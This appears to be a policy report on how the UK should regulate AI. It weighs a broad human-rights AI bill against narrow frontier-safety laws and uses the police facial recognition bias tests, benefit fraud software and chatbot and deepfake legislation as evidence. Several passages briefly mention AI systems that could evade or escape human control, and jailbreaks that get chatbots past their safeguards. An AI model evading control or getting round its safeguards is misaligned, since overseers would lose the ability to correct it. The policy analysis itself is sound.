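Alex Sobel, the MP behind the bill to ban superintelligence, also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights (JCHR), a committee of MPs and peers. Six days after he introduced that bill, the JCHR called for a much broader one, covering discrimination, privacy and redress as well as the most dangerous systems. People who want a wider scope don't usually deny that AI could help someone make a weapon. They object that a specialist institute is working on that risk, while a person already harmed by a faulty system must work out which regulator to approach. At least 13 regulators have some responsibility for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*.

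### Why harms to individuals count

Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, opened a Lords debate on 4 June 2026 by asking the government about the case for an AI bill covering every sector. He told peers that AI was keeping young people off job shortlists without their knowledge, and that they would have little redress even if they knew (Hansard (2026)). He said AI was also already harming benefit claimants, teachers and teenagers. Employers already use software to sort applications, whereas the risk of a biological attack has to be forecast. But Holmes gave no figure for how often the software sorts applications wrongly.

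Supporters also argue that these harms fall on people who are badly placed to object. A customer who dislikes a shop's chatbot can go to another shop, but a prisoner cannot choose another prison and a benefit claimant cannot apply to another welfare department. Few can afford a lawyer, and many do not know that a machine played a part in the decision, so they have no reason to complain about it. A low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence of how much harm AI is doing, which makes independent tests especially important.

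On the rights-based view, a person's claim to be treated fairly does not weaken because somebody else faces a larger danger, so comparing expected harms cannot justify the present focus. Suppose a council's software denies housing to a Black family because of their race. The council has wronged that family, and it cannot excuse itself by showing that the money needed to fix the software would save more lives, on average, if spent on a biosecurity laboratory.

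British law partly works this way. The Human Rights Act 1998 lets people rely in British courts on the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and forbids discrimination in the enjoyment of the other rights. But the Convention allows the state to interfere with private life where the law permits it and the interference is necessary for purposes such as public safety. Judges routinely weigh privacy against other interests, so rights can sometimes be traded. The rights-based case can accept this and still hold that the state owes each person a justification for what it does to them, and that the greater harm of a pandemic does not justify leaving a biased housing tool in use.

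The Convention also protects the right to life, and courts have held that states must take reasonable steps against known dangers to it. Someone who takes rights seriously should therefore want the government to work on bioweapons too. The argument supports covering both kinds of harm and limits what ministers may do to people, but they cannot use it to decide whether to spend the next £10 million on biologists or equality inspectors.

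Other safety laws also cover much more than preventing mass death. The medicines regulator collects reports of rashes as well as fatalities. Food producers must list allergens and may not mislead customers about contents. Buses have to take wheelchairs, and airlines owe passengers compensation for many long delays. An AI law confined to catastrophe would be unusual in comparison. This doesn't show that AISI itself should take on more, because separate bodies can handle different harms, as in aviation, where the inspectors who investigate crashes don't settle claims for late flights.

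### What the human rights committee found

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, is the fullest official statement of this case. The committee began its inquiry in July 2025, received more than 70 written submissions and held ten oral evidence sessions, where it questioned academics, regulators, large technology companies and campaigners. Witnesses at an October 2025 hearing came from Glitch, Amnesty International UK, Privacy International and Big Brother Watch. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, appeared in February 2026. The committee's specialist adviser was Karen Yeung, a professor of law, ethics and informatics at the University of Birmingham.

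The committee focused on three rights: equality and non-discrimination, privacy and data protection, and the right to an effective remedy. It had heard about people using AI to make sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, and about systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people. It had also heard about software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause, and cameras that scan faces in public without consent.

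It gave several reasons for thinking AI makes such problems worse. Nobody may be able to explain why a system produced a particular result, and the person affected may not know it was used. AI also works quickly and on a large scale. Expert witnesses also described AI's harms as "highly scalable", according to Computer Weekly's *UK's 'deregulatory' AI approach won't protect human rights*.

Widespread use of a biased hiring system weakens one argument for the present focus, that people the system rejects can apply elsewhere. A prejudiced manager can reject people at one company, but if, say, 500 employers buy the same biased screening tool, it may reject the same applicant at all of them. Each rejection is still reversible in principle, but together they could keep somebody out of work for years.

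The committee's most useful finding for the design of a law is that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers. If a council buys a tool built on an American company's model, the contract may leave the council responsible for whatever goes wrong, even though it cannot inspect or retrain the model. A tenant who sues would then be suing the party least able to fix the fault. The committee wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best placed to prevent the harm. Supporters of the narrow focus say much the same about pathogens, so both sides want this change, though for different reasons.

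Testimony of this kind is good evidence of how AI can harm people, but poor evidence of how often that happens. The committee's examples also have different causes. A man who makes a sexual deepfake is deliberately using AI to abuse someone, while a prison service that profiles inmates unfairly may think it is being objective. A criminal offence suits deliberate abuse but would do little about unfair profiling.

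### The bill it asked for

The committee made 20 recommendations, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026). The committee described the main parts of a bill in some detail but did not draft clauses.

The law would sort AI systems by risk. It would set light duties for tools used for shopping, planning social events and simple administration. Systems with a high risk of harming human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or use them. Companies at every stage, from design to use, would have to carry out due diligence by looking for risks to people's rights and acting on what they found. Their duties would depend on their role and how serious the risk was. The committee thought the EU's AI Act might be a useful starting point, with changes to suit the UK.

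Under the committee's proposals, organisations would have to tell people when they used AI in ways that could significantly affect them, and explain what they used it for. The committee also wants stronger rules on automated decisions. It warns in its summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop'" does not amount to meaningful human involvement. An official who approves 200 computer recommendations an hour, for example, is not really making the decisions.

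A single independent regulator would take concerns from the public, monitor harms, write codes of practice and punish companies that broke the rules. Rijo reports that it could also take systems off the market. The bill would fully implement the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a human rights treaty that the UK has signed but not ratified.

The committee would ban some uses outright, after a public consultation on the details. Its candidates include subliminal techniques, software that infers people's emotions, and the inappropriate use of profiling or biometric data, such as face scans. The ban would also cover very powerful systems that risk "widespread and very serious harm", including artificial superintelligence and systems able to evade human control. The broadest bill on offer therefore contains a version of the narrowest one, so MPs who want to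 stop superintelligence don't have to choose between Sobel's two proposals on principle, though they may think the shorter one is more likely to pass.

The plan for prior approval raises the hardest practical questions. "A high risk of causing harm to human rights" could describe a few dozen systems or many thousands, depending on how Parliament defined it. If recruitment software counted, as it does under the EU's Act, the regulator would need enough experts to judge a large and constantly changing set of products. A slow regulator would delay useful tools as well as harmful ones. The committee says that a bill should not place unjustified burdens on business, but it leaves most of the difficult drafting undone.

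The bill is also much larger than the one Labour promised. A witness had complained to the committee that Labour's version would not cover systems already in use, because the government described its scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's" (UK Parliament transcript).

### No reply by the deadline

The government had two months to respond to the committee, until 14 November. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* records that the deadline passed "with no commitments". The group and other organisations then wrote to Andy Burnham and Narayan to ask for a bill based on human rights.

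In March 2026, before the committee reported, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, then a technology minister, wrote that the UK "already complies with human rights obligations", including through the Human Rights Act (Parallel Parliament's *Digital Technology* (2026)). This only partly answers the committee's complaint. Even when a country has the right laws, people can fail to get a remedy because they don't know that AI was involved or cannot prove what it did.

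In the June debate Lloyd gave a fuller defence of regulation at the point of use, saying that existing regulators already understand their sectors. The government had written to 19 regulators in January, asking each for a plan to enable safe innovation with AI. When Lord Harper, a Conservative, pressed her on why Labour had dropped its promise to legislate, she repeated the argument about sectors. That is a reasonable argument against a single regulator for everything, but it doesn't explain why the promised duties on a few frontier developers disappeared, since no sector regulator supervises those companies as model developers.

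### Supporters who want different laws

The Ada Lovelace Institute agrees with the JCHR that voluntary arrangements are inadequate. Holmes told the Lords that the institute had called the government's approach chronically insufficient. In 2024 the institute argued that testing a model by itself provides little evidence of whether a product is safe in a school or hospital, and that AISI should be one part of a wider system with the power to block unsafe products. Its proposal would therefore keep AISI's testers and add regulators alongside them, which is different from arguing that AISI studies the wrong subjects.

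Holmes first introduced his own proposal, the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, in 2023 and brought it back in 2025. It would create an AI Authority, mainly to coordinate existing regulators and look for gaps between them. Businesses that develop or use AI would appoint an AI responsible officer, and developers would have to account for the copyrighted material in their training data. In June he asked for principles "on a statutory footing" and described common law, the law that judges develop case by case, as agile enough to apply them. His approach is close to the government's 2023 white paper with legal force added. It would be much lighter than the JCHR's system of approvals and bans, and so less able to stop a harmful product before it reached anyone.

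The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British trade unions, published a draft bill in 2024 that covers only AI at work. Employers would have to consult unions before introducing high-risk AI, and workers and job applicants could ask for a person to review important decisions. The duties fall mainly on the employer, whereas the JCHR wants to move responsibility back towards the developer. A worker might reasonably want both, since the developer can correct the software but only the employer can decide not to use it to sack people.

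The fact-checking charity Full Fact is mainly concerned with false information, which fits less neatly into a system of individual rights. If AI-generated falsehoods mislead voters, there may be no individual who can bring a claim, and a government that tries to suppress the falsehoods may interfere with free speech. The 2025 letter that excluded bias from AISI's focus also excluded freedom of speech, so misinformation is one of the harder subjects to assign to any organisation.

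Speakers in the June debate were also divided. Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a former Lord Chief Justice, wanted one set of principles and preferably one regulator. Harper supported a short law that would make existing regulators apply common principles, but opposed a new regulator. Baroness Harding, another Conservative, wanted a commission like the Warnock committee, which worked out an approach to human embryology in the 1980s. Lord Watson of Invergowrie, a Labour peer, used much of his speech to warn about superintelligence. All four could say they supported action across sectors, but they probably would not all vote for the same bill (Hansard).

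Lord Young of Acton opposed the idea. He argued that AI companies have a commercial incentive to make their products safe, citing Anthropic's decision to let AISI test its Mythos model, and that regulation would favour large companies over small rivals. Favouring large companies is a real drawback of any broad law. But his argument about incentives is more convincing for spectacular dangers than for ordinary unfairness. If a company's model breaks into a bank's systems, the company will hear about it from the bank, the police and the newspapers. If its recruitment tool marks down good candidates over 50, the employer and the candidates may never notice, and the company loses little by not fixing it.

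### A test of police facial recognition

The clearest British measurement of unequal results from an AI system is the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The Home Office commissioned the laboratory to test the software that police use to search the Police National Database. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera, and the software looks for similar faces among about 19 million photographs taken in custody. Police forces and other agencies run around 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the government's *Summary* (2025) of the test.

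The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets, including 98 Asian, 111 Black and 168 white people. The laboratory searched for them in a test database of about 180,000 custody photographs, with roughly equal numbers of men and women from each of the three groups. In 3,513 searches, the database had another picture of the volunteer, and the software ranked the right person first 3,510 times. In a further 3,914 searches, the database had no picture of the volunteer, so any match was false.

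The number of false matches depends on a threshold, the similarity score that a face must reach before the software reports it. The table shows how often the software found people who were in the database, and how often it returned at least one wrong face for people who were not.

| Threshold | Right person found | False match, white people | False match, Asian people | False match, Black people | False match, Black women |
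|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.75, where false matches were common enough to compare properly, a search for a Black person was about ten times as likely to produce a false match as a search for a white person. That gap is much too large to be chance. At 0.80 the ratio was about 140, but it is unreliable because the margin of error on the figure for white people is as large as the figure itself, which could easily come from a single volunteer. Newspaper figures such as "almost 100 times" for Black and white women have the same weakness.

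At a threshold of 0.80, false matches mainly affected Black women, while the rate for Black men was only 0.4%. The strictest threshold removed false matches for everyone but left another inequality, because the software then found 98% of Asian people who were in the database, 91% of white people and 87% of Black people.

A false match harms someone in the database who looks like the unidentified person in the submitted picture and may become a suspect as a result. The National Physical Laboratory estimated who would be falsely matched if police searched for each group in proportion to its share of arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would make up 9% of the leading false matches, although they accounted for about 1% of arrests among the groups studied. White men would make up 29%, against 69% of arrests. The test database held equal numbers from each group, unlike the real one, so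 these figures are better evidence of the direction of the bias than of its size. The laboratory also found that the choice of people to search for can affect the demographic balance of false matches more than the software does.

The police response matters at least as much as the test. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the decision a month later because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches producing a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

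It is hard to know how many real suspects the police would have missed at the higher threshold. In the laboratory, the strictest setting still found 92% of the right people, so if police pictures were as good as the volunteers' photographs, most of the lost leads would have been false. But images from security cameras are often worse, and neither the Home Office nor the police chiefs would reveal which threshold they were using.

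Ministers knew about the bias by October 2024 (Parallel Parliament, *Police*). The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, did not hear of it until late November 2025, despite regular meetings with the Home Office and the police. Its deputy commissioner called this "disappointing" (*Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*, 2025). Several police and crime commissioners, the elected officials who oversee forces, described "a concerning in-built bias" (Preston, Lowe and colleagues, *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report*).

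The government defends these searches by saying that people check every match. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer reviews the result, and they must look for other evidence before acting. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, as Wilding and Boffey note, though nobody knew how many innocent people officers had questioned. A year later, police inspectors found that some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence, not evidence. In a small number of cases, officers had relied too heavily on matches and acted inappropriately, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. The inspectors also found that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted.

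The laboratory test is strong evidence that the software itself causes more false matches for some groups, because the testers controlled everything else about the searches. The evidence that those matches led police to treat people unequally is much weaker, and nobody has publicly traced a wrongful arrest to this database.

The government has since bought a replacement algorithm, which it says has no statistically significant bias. On 4 November 2026 it also promised a law on police use of facial recognition and similar technology, with a new independent oversight body (Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026)). William Webster, who holds the existing oversight post, welcomed the plan but asked what powers and resources the new body would have (Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation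 response* (2026)). Either side can use this episode. Ministers are dealing with a serious bias through a specific law, without a general AI bill, but they took more than two years from the first warning to propose that law, and for most of that time the regulator with an interest in the problem did not know about it.

### Benefits and jobs

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has also found unequal results in software that picks out claims for universal credit advances (early benefit payments) for fraud checks. The Guardian reported in December 2024 that an internal assessment had found a "statistically significant outcome disparity" related to people's age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department had not tested for differences by race or sex.

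This is weaker evidence than the facial recognition test. The DWP withheld details of which groups its software singled out, so outsiders cannot tell how large the disparity was or how much of it came from errors. The finding also does not show whether officials would have been fairer without the software. The department said it had no immediate concerns about discrimination and that a person always made the final decision. But an investigation can delay a payment to somebody who urgently needs it, even if the official eventually clears them.

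The effect of AI on jobs is more disputed. In *Generative AI and Labor Market Outcomes* (2025), Bouke Klein Teeselink, an economist at King's College London, compared British companies by how much of their staff's work language models can help with. He found that within three years of ChatGPT's release, employment at the more exposed companies had fallen by about 4.5% relative to the others, and junior employment by about 5.8%. AI may not be responsible for the whole difference, because companies with many office workers differ from the rest in other ways. Some had hired heavily during the pandemic, and higher interest rates may have affected them more.

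In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in Denmark across 11 occupations where chatbots are useful, including software development and customer support, and linked their answers to official pay records. They found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations, and could rule out an average effect larger than about 1%. The design is stronger than the British study's because it uses information on which workers and employers had adopted the technology. But it is less suited to detecting effects on people whom companies never hired, and Danish employers may behave differently from British ones.

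Both studies predate the much more capable AI agents of 2026, so neither is a good guide to what will happen next. Job losses also fit the rights-based argument less well than discrimination does, because refusing someone a job over their race is illegal and replacing a clerk with software usually is not. The JCHR's bill would do little for that clerk, and even the TUC's would mainly require the employer to consult the union first. A government worried about mass unemployment would probably get more from training, taxes and benefits than from an AI regulator.

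## The case for a narrow AI law with separate action on other harms

One can think that catastrophic risks need their own law, and that people harmed in ordinary ways need better protection, without wanting one Act to do both. This middle view has two main versions. In one, Parliament passes a short public-safety law for frontier AI developers and updates other laws one by one to address other harms. In the other, the law still covers only those few developers but makes them answerable for many kinds of harm.

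### A safety bill with conditions

In September 2024 the press reported that Labour's promised bill would only make developers' voluntary safety commitments binding and turn AISI into a public body at arm's length from ministers. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), written with researchers from Oxford and Cambridge, accepted a bill that narrow on two conditions. Ministers would have to publish a plan alongside it for closing the known gaps in other laws before the next election, and give existing regulators much more money, expertise and power.

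The institute thought a narrow bill was justifiable because the government could deal with bias and privacy by other means, not because it considered them less important than public safety. If ministers passed the bill but never provided those other means, the justification would fail. The paper therefore supports a narrow bill only if its conditions are met.

Sector regulators still needed much strengthening at the time. The government had set aside £10 million to improve existing regulators' ability to deal with AI, compared with £400 million for AISI up to the end of the decade. Educational technology had no regulator. Ministers did not list strengthening sector regulators among the purposes of Burnham's £500 million in the 2026 Budget.

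The Tony Blair Institute also preferred the name "frontier-AI safety bill" to "AI bill", because the shorter name would suggest that Parliament had dealt with AI as a whole. It warned against describing AISI's role purely in terms of national security, and Peter Kyle came close to doing this five months later.

Under the paper's plan, AISI would have a statutory footing but would not become a regulator. It would report on whether companies were complying and leave enforcement to others. For the time being, ministers could impose penalties. AISI would also share what it learned with the sector regulators. If its testers found that a model invented drug doses, for instance, the medicines regulator could use that finding without testing the model itself. This is one of the paper's better ideas because it lets a specialist body help with wider harms without taking responsibility for them.

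Staff from Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta contributed to the paper, though they did not necessarily endorse all of it. Their involvement suggests that at least some of the industry found a law like this acceptable. It is also a reason for some caution, because developers have an interest in a bill that covers few harms and gives AISI no power to punish them.

Part of the argument is out of date. The institute judged that the frontier models of 2024 posed limited risks to cyber security and biosecurity, so strict rules were not yet justified. That judgement no longer holds after AISI's 2026 cyber tests, which strengthens the case for the safety bill. The paper also repeatedly advised ministers not to rush, and they have not rushed.

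### Different laws for different problems

Ritchie and colleagues divided up the work in more detail in 2025. They proposed a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI development, and wanted it soon, whereas the Tony Blair Institute had left open whether a new regulator was needed. Other laws would change separately:

- Parliament would update the law on discrimination, copyright and AI agents.
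- Regulators would have a limited but important role if AI seriously disrupted the labour market.
- Researchers would do more technical work on AI-generated misinformation before anyone settled on a response.
- Biological design tools, which help scientists design things such as proteins, would get defensive measures of their own.

These problems have little in common apart from the technology. A copyright law has to settle who may use whose work and on what terms, while a law on agents has to settle who pays when software buys the wrong thing or damages somebody's computer. An expert on model safeguards would have no special insight into either. Even the gravest dangers don't all fit into one law. A specialised biological tool can be far smaller than a frontier chatbot, so a law written for the largest general-purpose models could miss it.

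Ritchie and colleagues disagree with a common objection to any frontier law, that the state should regulate uses of AI and leave the technology alone. They point out that Britain already regulates many products at several stages. A drug company has to show that a medicine is safe enough to sell, the doctor has to prescribe it properly, and the patient may not sell it on. Their more speculative argument is that if thousands of products come to depend on a handful of models, a fault in one model could affect all of them at once, much as the failure of a large bank spreads through the economy.

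That banking argument does not fully support a law confined to public safety. A fault that spreads through thousands of products could as easily be a tendency to mark down applicants with foreign names as a security hole. If a regulator is already supervising the developer, it is natural to ask why it should look for only one of these faults.

### Few companies, many harms

Oliver Ritchie's 2026 essay *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* takes roughly that step. He would require tests before release and set up a single regulator for the most powerful models. The regulator would deal with, for example, models that help someone hack a bank or make a biological weapon, models that might escape human control, and models that start sexual conversations with children. He groups these problems together because the developer can fix them and the people who use the model mostly cannot.

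He also thinks this would mean less regulation overall. If the government wants chatbots to resist jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards, it can ask a few developers once instead of asking thousands of businesses that have bought access to the models and can't retrain them. Companies would still have to follow the ordinary rules on how they use AI, just as drivers have to obey speed limits even though carmakers have to fit seatbelts.

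Ritchie points out that if an American model helps somebody start a pandemic, a British ban on the model will not keep the virus out. But if a model is too easily drawn into sexual talk with a child, Britain can keep it off the British market, and it makes little difference here if the United States allows it. A British law on its own may therefore do more about some of the wider harms than about the worst dangers. This is a problem for anyone who wants Parliament to legislate only on catastrophe, though Jonathan Reynolds's worry about losing access to American models would still apply.

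The approach has limits. A law covering a handful of developers would not reach a small firm that built a companion app on a downloaded open-weight model. Other harms depend too much on how a business uses the model. One employer may ask a model to sort applications by relevant experience and another may ask it to find people who "fit the team", and the developer usually won't know about either request. Sexual conversations with children are an unusually easy example because nobody defends them. The regulator would find it much harder to say how even-handed a model should be about politics, or which definition of fairness it should meet.

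Ritchie openly makes a political pitch to Labour, citing polls in which 89% of the public wanted an independent AI regulator and 85% wanted stronger laws to make AI safe and secure. These figures are good evidence that a bill would be popular, but they do not show which harms voters want it to cover.

### Chatbots: a crime or a regulated service?

Ministers have not introduced a frontier bill of either kind, but they have passed or proposed several separate laws. The table shows where the main ones stood in early December 2026.

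| Measure | Legal position |
|---|---|
| Crime of creating, or asking someone to create, a sexual deepfake of an adult | In force since 6 February 2026 |
| Crime of making or supplying a tool for such images | Parliament passed it in April 2026 |
| Crimes involving tools that generate child sexual abuse images | Parliament passed them in April 2026; the one for England and Wales was not in force in July |
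| Power to put more chatbots under the Online Safety Act | In force since April 2026, but ministers have not yet used it |
| Crime of supplying an unsafe chatbot | The Lords gave it up on 16 April 2026 |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Not yet law on 30 November 2026 |

The argument over chatbots began with a gap in the Online Safety Act 2023. The Act covers search services and "user-to-user" services, where people can see what others post. In *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, Hanson and Levitt (2026) admitted that this left some AI services unregulated. The Act covers a chatbot that searches the live internet, but not one that answers only from its own model and doesn't let users share the results, even though both can pose the same danger to a child.

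In a debate in December 2025, Kanishka Narayan asked MPs to tell him about any gaps in the Online Safety Act's treatment of chatbots (Hersey's *UK minister asks lawmakers to point out Online Safety Act’s gaps* (2025)). A large gap became public soon afterwards. Grok, a chatbot built into the social network X, was producing sexualised images. The communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X, but it could not treat the standalone version of Grok in the same way. On 16 February 2026 the government promised to move quickly to close the loophole (Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026)).

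Baroness Kidron, an independent peer who campaigns on children's safety online, wanted to go further and criminalise unsafe chatbots. The Lords backed her on 18 March. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) quotes part of her proposal, which would have made it an offence to "create, supply, or otherwise make available" a chatbot that promoted terrorism or real-world violence, threatened national security or encouraged people to endanger public safety. Supplying a chatbot without assessing those risks would also have been an offence. For users under 18, the list also included pornography, bullying and encouragement of suicide, self-injury or eating disorders, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026). The maximum sentence would have been five years in prison.

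A criminal offence gets executives' attention, and Kidron's amendments would have made senior executives personally liable. But AISI has found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it has tested, so a determined user could probably make nearly any general-purpose chatbot break a rule about what it "produces". Whether the offence was fair would have depended on how far the courts excused a company that had looked for the risks and dealt with them. The rule requiring a risk assessment was much easier to defend.

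The government preferred to bring the chatbots under the Online Safety Act, where Ofcom would judge whether a company's precautions were good enough. When Kidron brought her amendments back to the Lords on 16 April, she complained that she had met "process, not action" throughout (Parallel Parliament). Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister, told peers that they agreed on the aim and disagreed only about what would be effective and enforceable. The Lords voted 121 to 115 not to insist on her amendments (UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026)). Had four peers switched sides, the question would only have gone back to the Commons.

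Kidron told peers that the government's version would bring neither enforcement nor redress. She was too pessimistic about enforcement, because *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Part 17* (2026) lets ministers give Ofcom its usual powers over AI services, including the power to fine them. Her point about redress was stronger, since a fine on the company does nothing for a family whose child has been hurt.

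The larger weakness is that the new power covers only illegal content and the use of AI to commit or assist certain crimes. Ministers can require chatbots to guard against encouraging suicide, which is illegal, but perhaps not against coaching a teenager to eat very little, which may well be legal. Even Ritchie's example is uncertain, because the existing offence of sexual communication with a child applies to an adult seeking sexual gratification, and a chatbot is not an adult and seeks no gratification. Ministers would have to change the definitions to fix this, which they may be able to do.

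No new duties apply yet. On 8 December the government began a seven-week consultation on how to use the power, and it plans to lay regulations before Parliament in 2027 (DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026)). That will be at least ten months after it promised to move quickly. By then most British children will have been using AI chatbots for some time. In November Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) found that children were more likely than adults to use them.

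### Deepfakes and cyber security

The law on sexual deepfakes shows that a separate law can fit a harm closely. It applies to the person who makes or requests the picture, whatever software they use, so Parliament didn't have to define frontier AI or decide which companies to include. Parliament has also dealt with the software, and it is now an offence under the 2026 Act to make, adapt or supply something "for use as a generator" of such images (*Purported intimate image generators*).

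Another part of the same legislation deals with a legal obstacle to testing that a general AI law could easily have overlooked. A company that wants to know whether its model can produce images of child sexual abuse has to try to make some, which is a serious crime. Lord Hanson described a new defence for government-authorised testers (Parallel Parliament's *All 3 Debates between Baroness Kidron and Lord Hanson of Flint*).

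But a law written for one specific harm can leave gaps. In the same debates, Kidron complained that ministers had narrowed an earlier proposal of hers to cover only files made exclusively to produce child abuse images. It would not cover a general-purpose model that can also produce them. She had tabled another amendment requiring services to assess that risk, but Hanson opposed it because he thought it would duplicate the Online Safety Act.

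Passing an offence doesn't always bring it into force, either. Parliament passed an offence of creating a sexual deepfake of an adult in June 2025, but it took effect only on 6 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Provisions regarding intimate image-related offences in Data (Use and Access) Act*. Nobody could be prosecuted under it for almost eight months. Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* attributes the change to the controversy over Grok. In July the official text of *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 72* (2026), on tools that generate child abuse images, was still marked "Prospective", meaning ministers had not yet brought it into force.

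Legislation on cyber security has taken longer, although ministers say cyber attacks are among the threats they care about most. Martin (2026), in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*, reported on 16 November that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill had been in development for more than five years. A Lords committee had just concluded that the bill fell short of the security standards the country needed. The Commons considered the Lords' changes on 24 November (Business Quarter, *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges*, 2026), but the bill had not become law by the end of the month.

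The bill would make organisations report serious attacks within 24 hours and would increase fines. But its rules for essential services did not cover government services in general, which was embarrassing because the November attack hit the Department for Work and Pensions. Ministers then promised an amendment committing them to review whether to extend the rules (Prime Minister's Office). The delay suggests that ministers caring less about the wider harms is not the only reason separate laws are slow.

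### Waiting for a scandal

Critics of separate action argue that it comes only after a scandal, and the Grok affair mostly supports them. But Parliament had already outlawed the creation of sexual deepfakes, and MPs had asked about chatbots and suicide in November 2025, so ministers knew about both problems before the scandal made them hurry. Kidron said officials had given the same reasons for delay during two earlier bills, including legal difficulties and the limited capacity of Ofcom and the police.

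One broad law would not necessarily have been quicker. The Online Safety Act was a broad law that took years to prepare. Parliament passed it almost a year after ChatGPT came out, and its definitions still missed many chatbots. A general AI Act would need definitions too, and eventually somebody would launch a product that fell between them. A broad law can deal with this by letting ministers amend it, but that gives Parliament less control over the changes. Under the government's chatbot plan, Parliament will be able to accept or reject the regulations but not rewrite them. Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* quotes a critic of the plan who objected to the use of such wide powers.

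A more serious problem is that scandals also determine which harms get a law. Almost everybody condemns child abuse and sexual deepfakes, and the victims can often show what somebody did to them, whereas a job applicant filtered out by biased software usually has no evidence of it. Ritchie and colleagues wanted Parliament to update the law on three subjects (discrimination, copyright and AI agents), but none of the measures in the table is mainly about any of them. The promised law on police facial recognition comes closest, and it followed an official test and much bad publicity.

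Supporters of a wider bill also fear that once Parliament had passed a narrow one, ministers would lose interest in the rest. The Tony Blair Institute gave the example of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which was created in 2018 and was supposed to become independent of government later. It never did, and the institute thought this had made the centre less effective. The 2023 white paper also said that regulators might be given a duty to have "due regard" to its principles, but that duty was never introduced. So far, though, Parliament has passed some of the separate laws but not the narrow AI bill.

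Ritchie's version avoids some of this risk by putting a few of the wider harms into the first law. The alternative is to put a deadline for the second step into that law. Parliament has tried a mild form of this with chatbots. The 2026 Act requires ministers to report by 31 December on their progress towards regulations, unless they have published a draft by then. Ministers opened their consultation 23 days before the deadline, so the deadline may have helped. Kidron had dismissed the idea in April, and she was right that it obliges ministers only to report, so they can comply by telling Parliament that they have held a consultation.

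## Whether threats to life can be separated from other harms

Anyone who wants separate treatment for the gravest AI dangers has to say which ones those are. "Life and limb" sounds clear enough, but people who use phrases like it may be drawing any of four distinctions:

- physical harm, as opposed to loss of money, privacy or rights
- harm to many people, as opposed to one or a few
- sudden harm, as opposed to damage that builds up over months or years
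- deliberate misuse by a criminal or hostile state, as opposed to harm from ordinary use

An engineered pandemic meets all four tests, which is probably why people often choose it as the example. Most other harms meet only some of them.

The remit of the AI Security Institute (AISI) does not follow any of these tests exactly. It includes child sexual abuse, which may have a single victim, and fraud, which fails the physical test. AISI has tested, for example, whether models will explain how to embezzle from an employer and get past its internal controls. Loss of control, another concern in Kyle's letter, need not involve misuse. AISI's published agenda also includes some slow, unintended harms, such as widespread overreliance on AI, labour market upheaval and people's one-sided emotional bonds with chatbots.

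The AI Security Institute (AISI) drew the line differently in its December 2025 trends report, saying that it studies social effects "closely coupled with capability progress" and leaves out "more diffuse economic or environmental effects". That distinction explains AISI's interest in persuasion, because more capable models may be more persuasive. It fits less well with the labour market, which is also on AISI's agenda. The remit is better understood as a list of subjects that ministers and researchers chose for practical reasons.

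### Three cases

The table applies the four tests to three invented cases.

| Case | Physical? | Many victims? | Sudden? | Deliberate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man kills himself after months of talking to a companion chatbot | Yes | One, though the chatbot may have millions of users | No | No |
| Criminals use AI to shut down a hospital's computers | Only if patients miss treatment they need | Possibly hundreds | Yes | Yes |
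| An algorithm wrongly stops a disabled woman's benefits | Only if she goes without food, heating or care | One, or thousands if the error is systematic | The payment stops at once, but the harm builds up | No |

The man's suicide is the only case in which somebody certainly dies, but it does worst on the other three tests. The hospital attack looks much more like a security threat, although the criminals only lock some files. Patients die if a surgeon cannot see a scan or a blood result arrives too late, so the number of deaths depends partly on how well the hospital can work using paper records.

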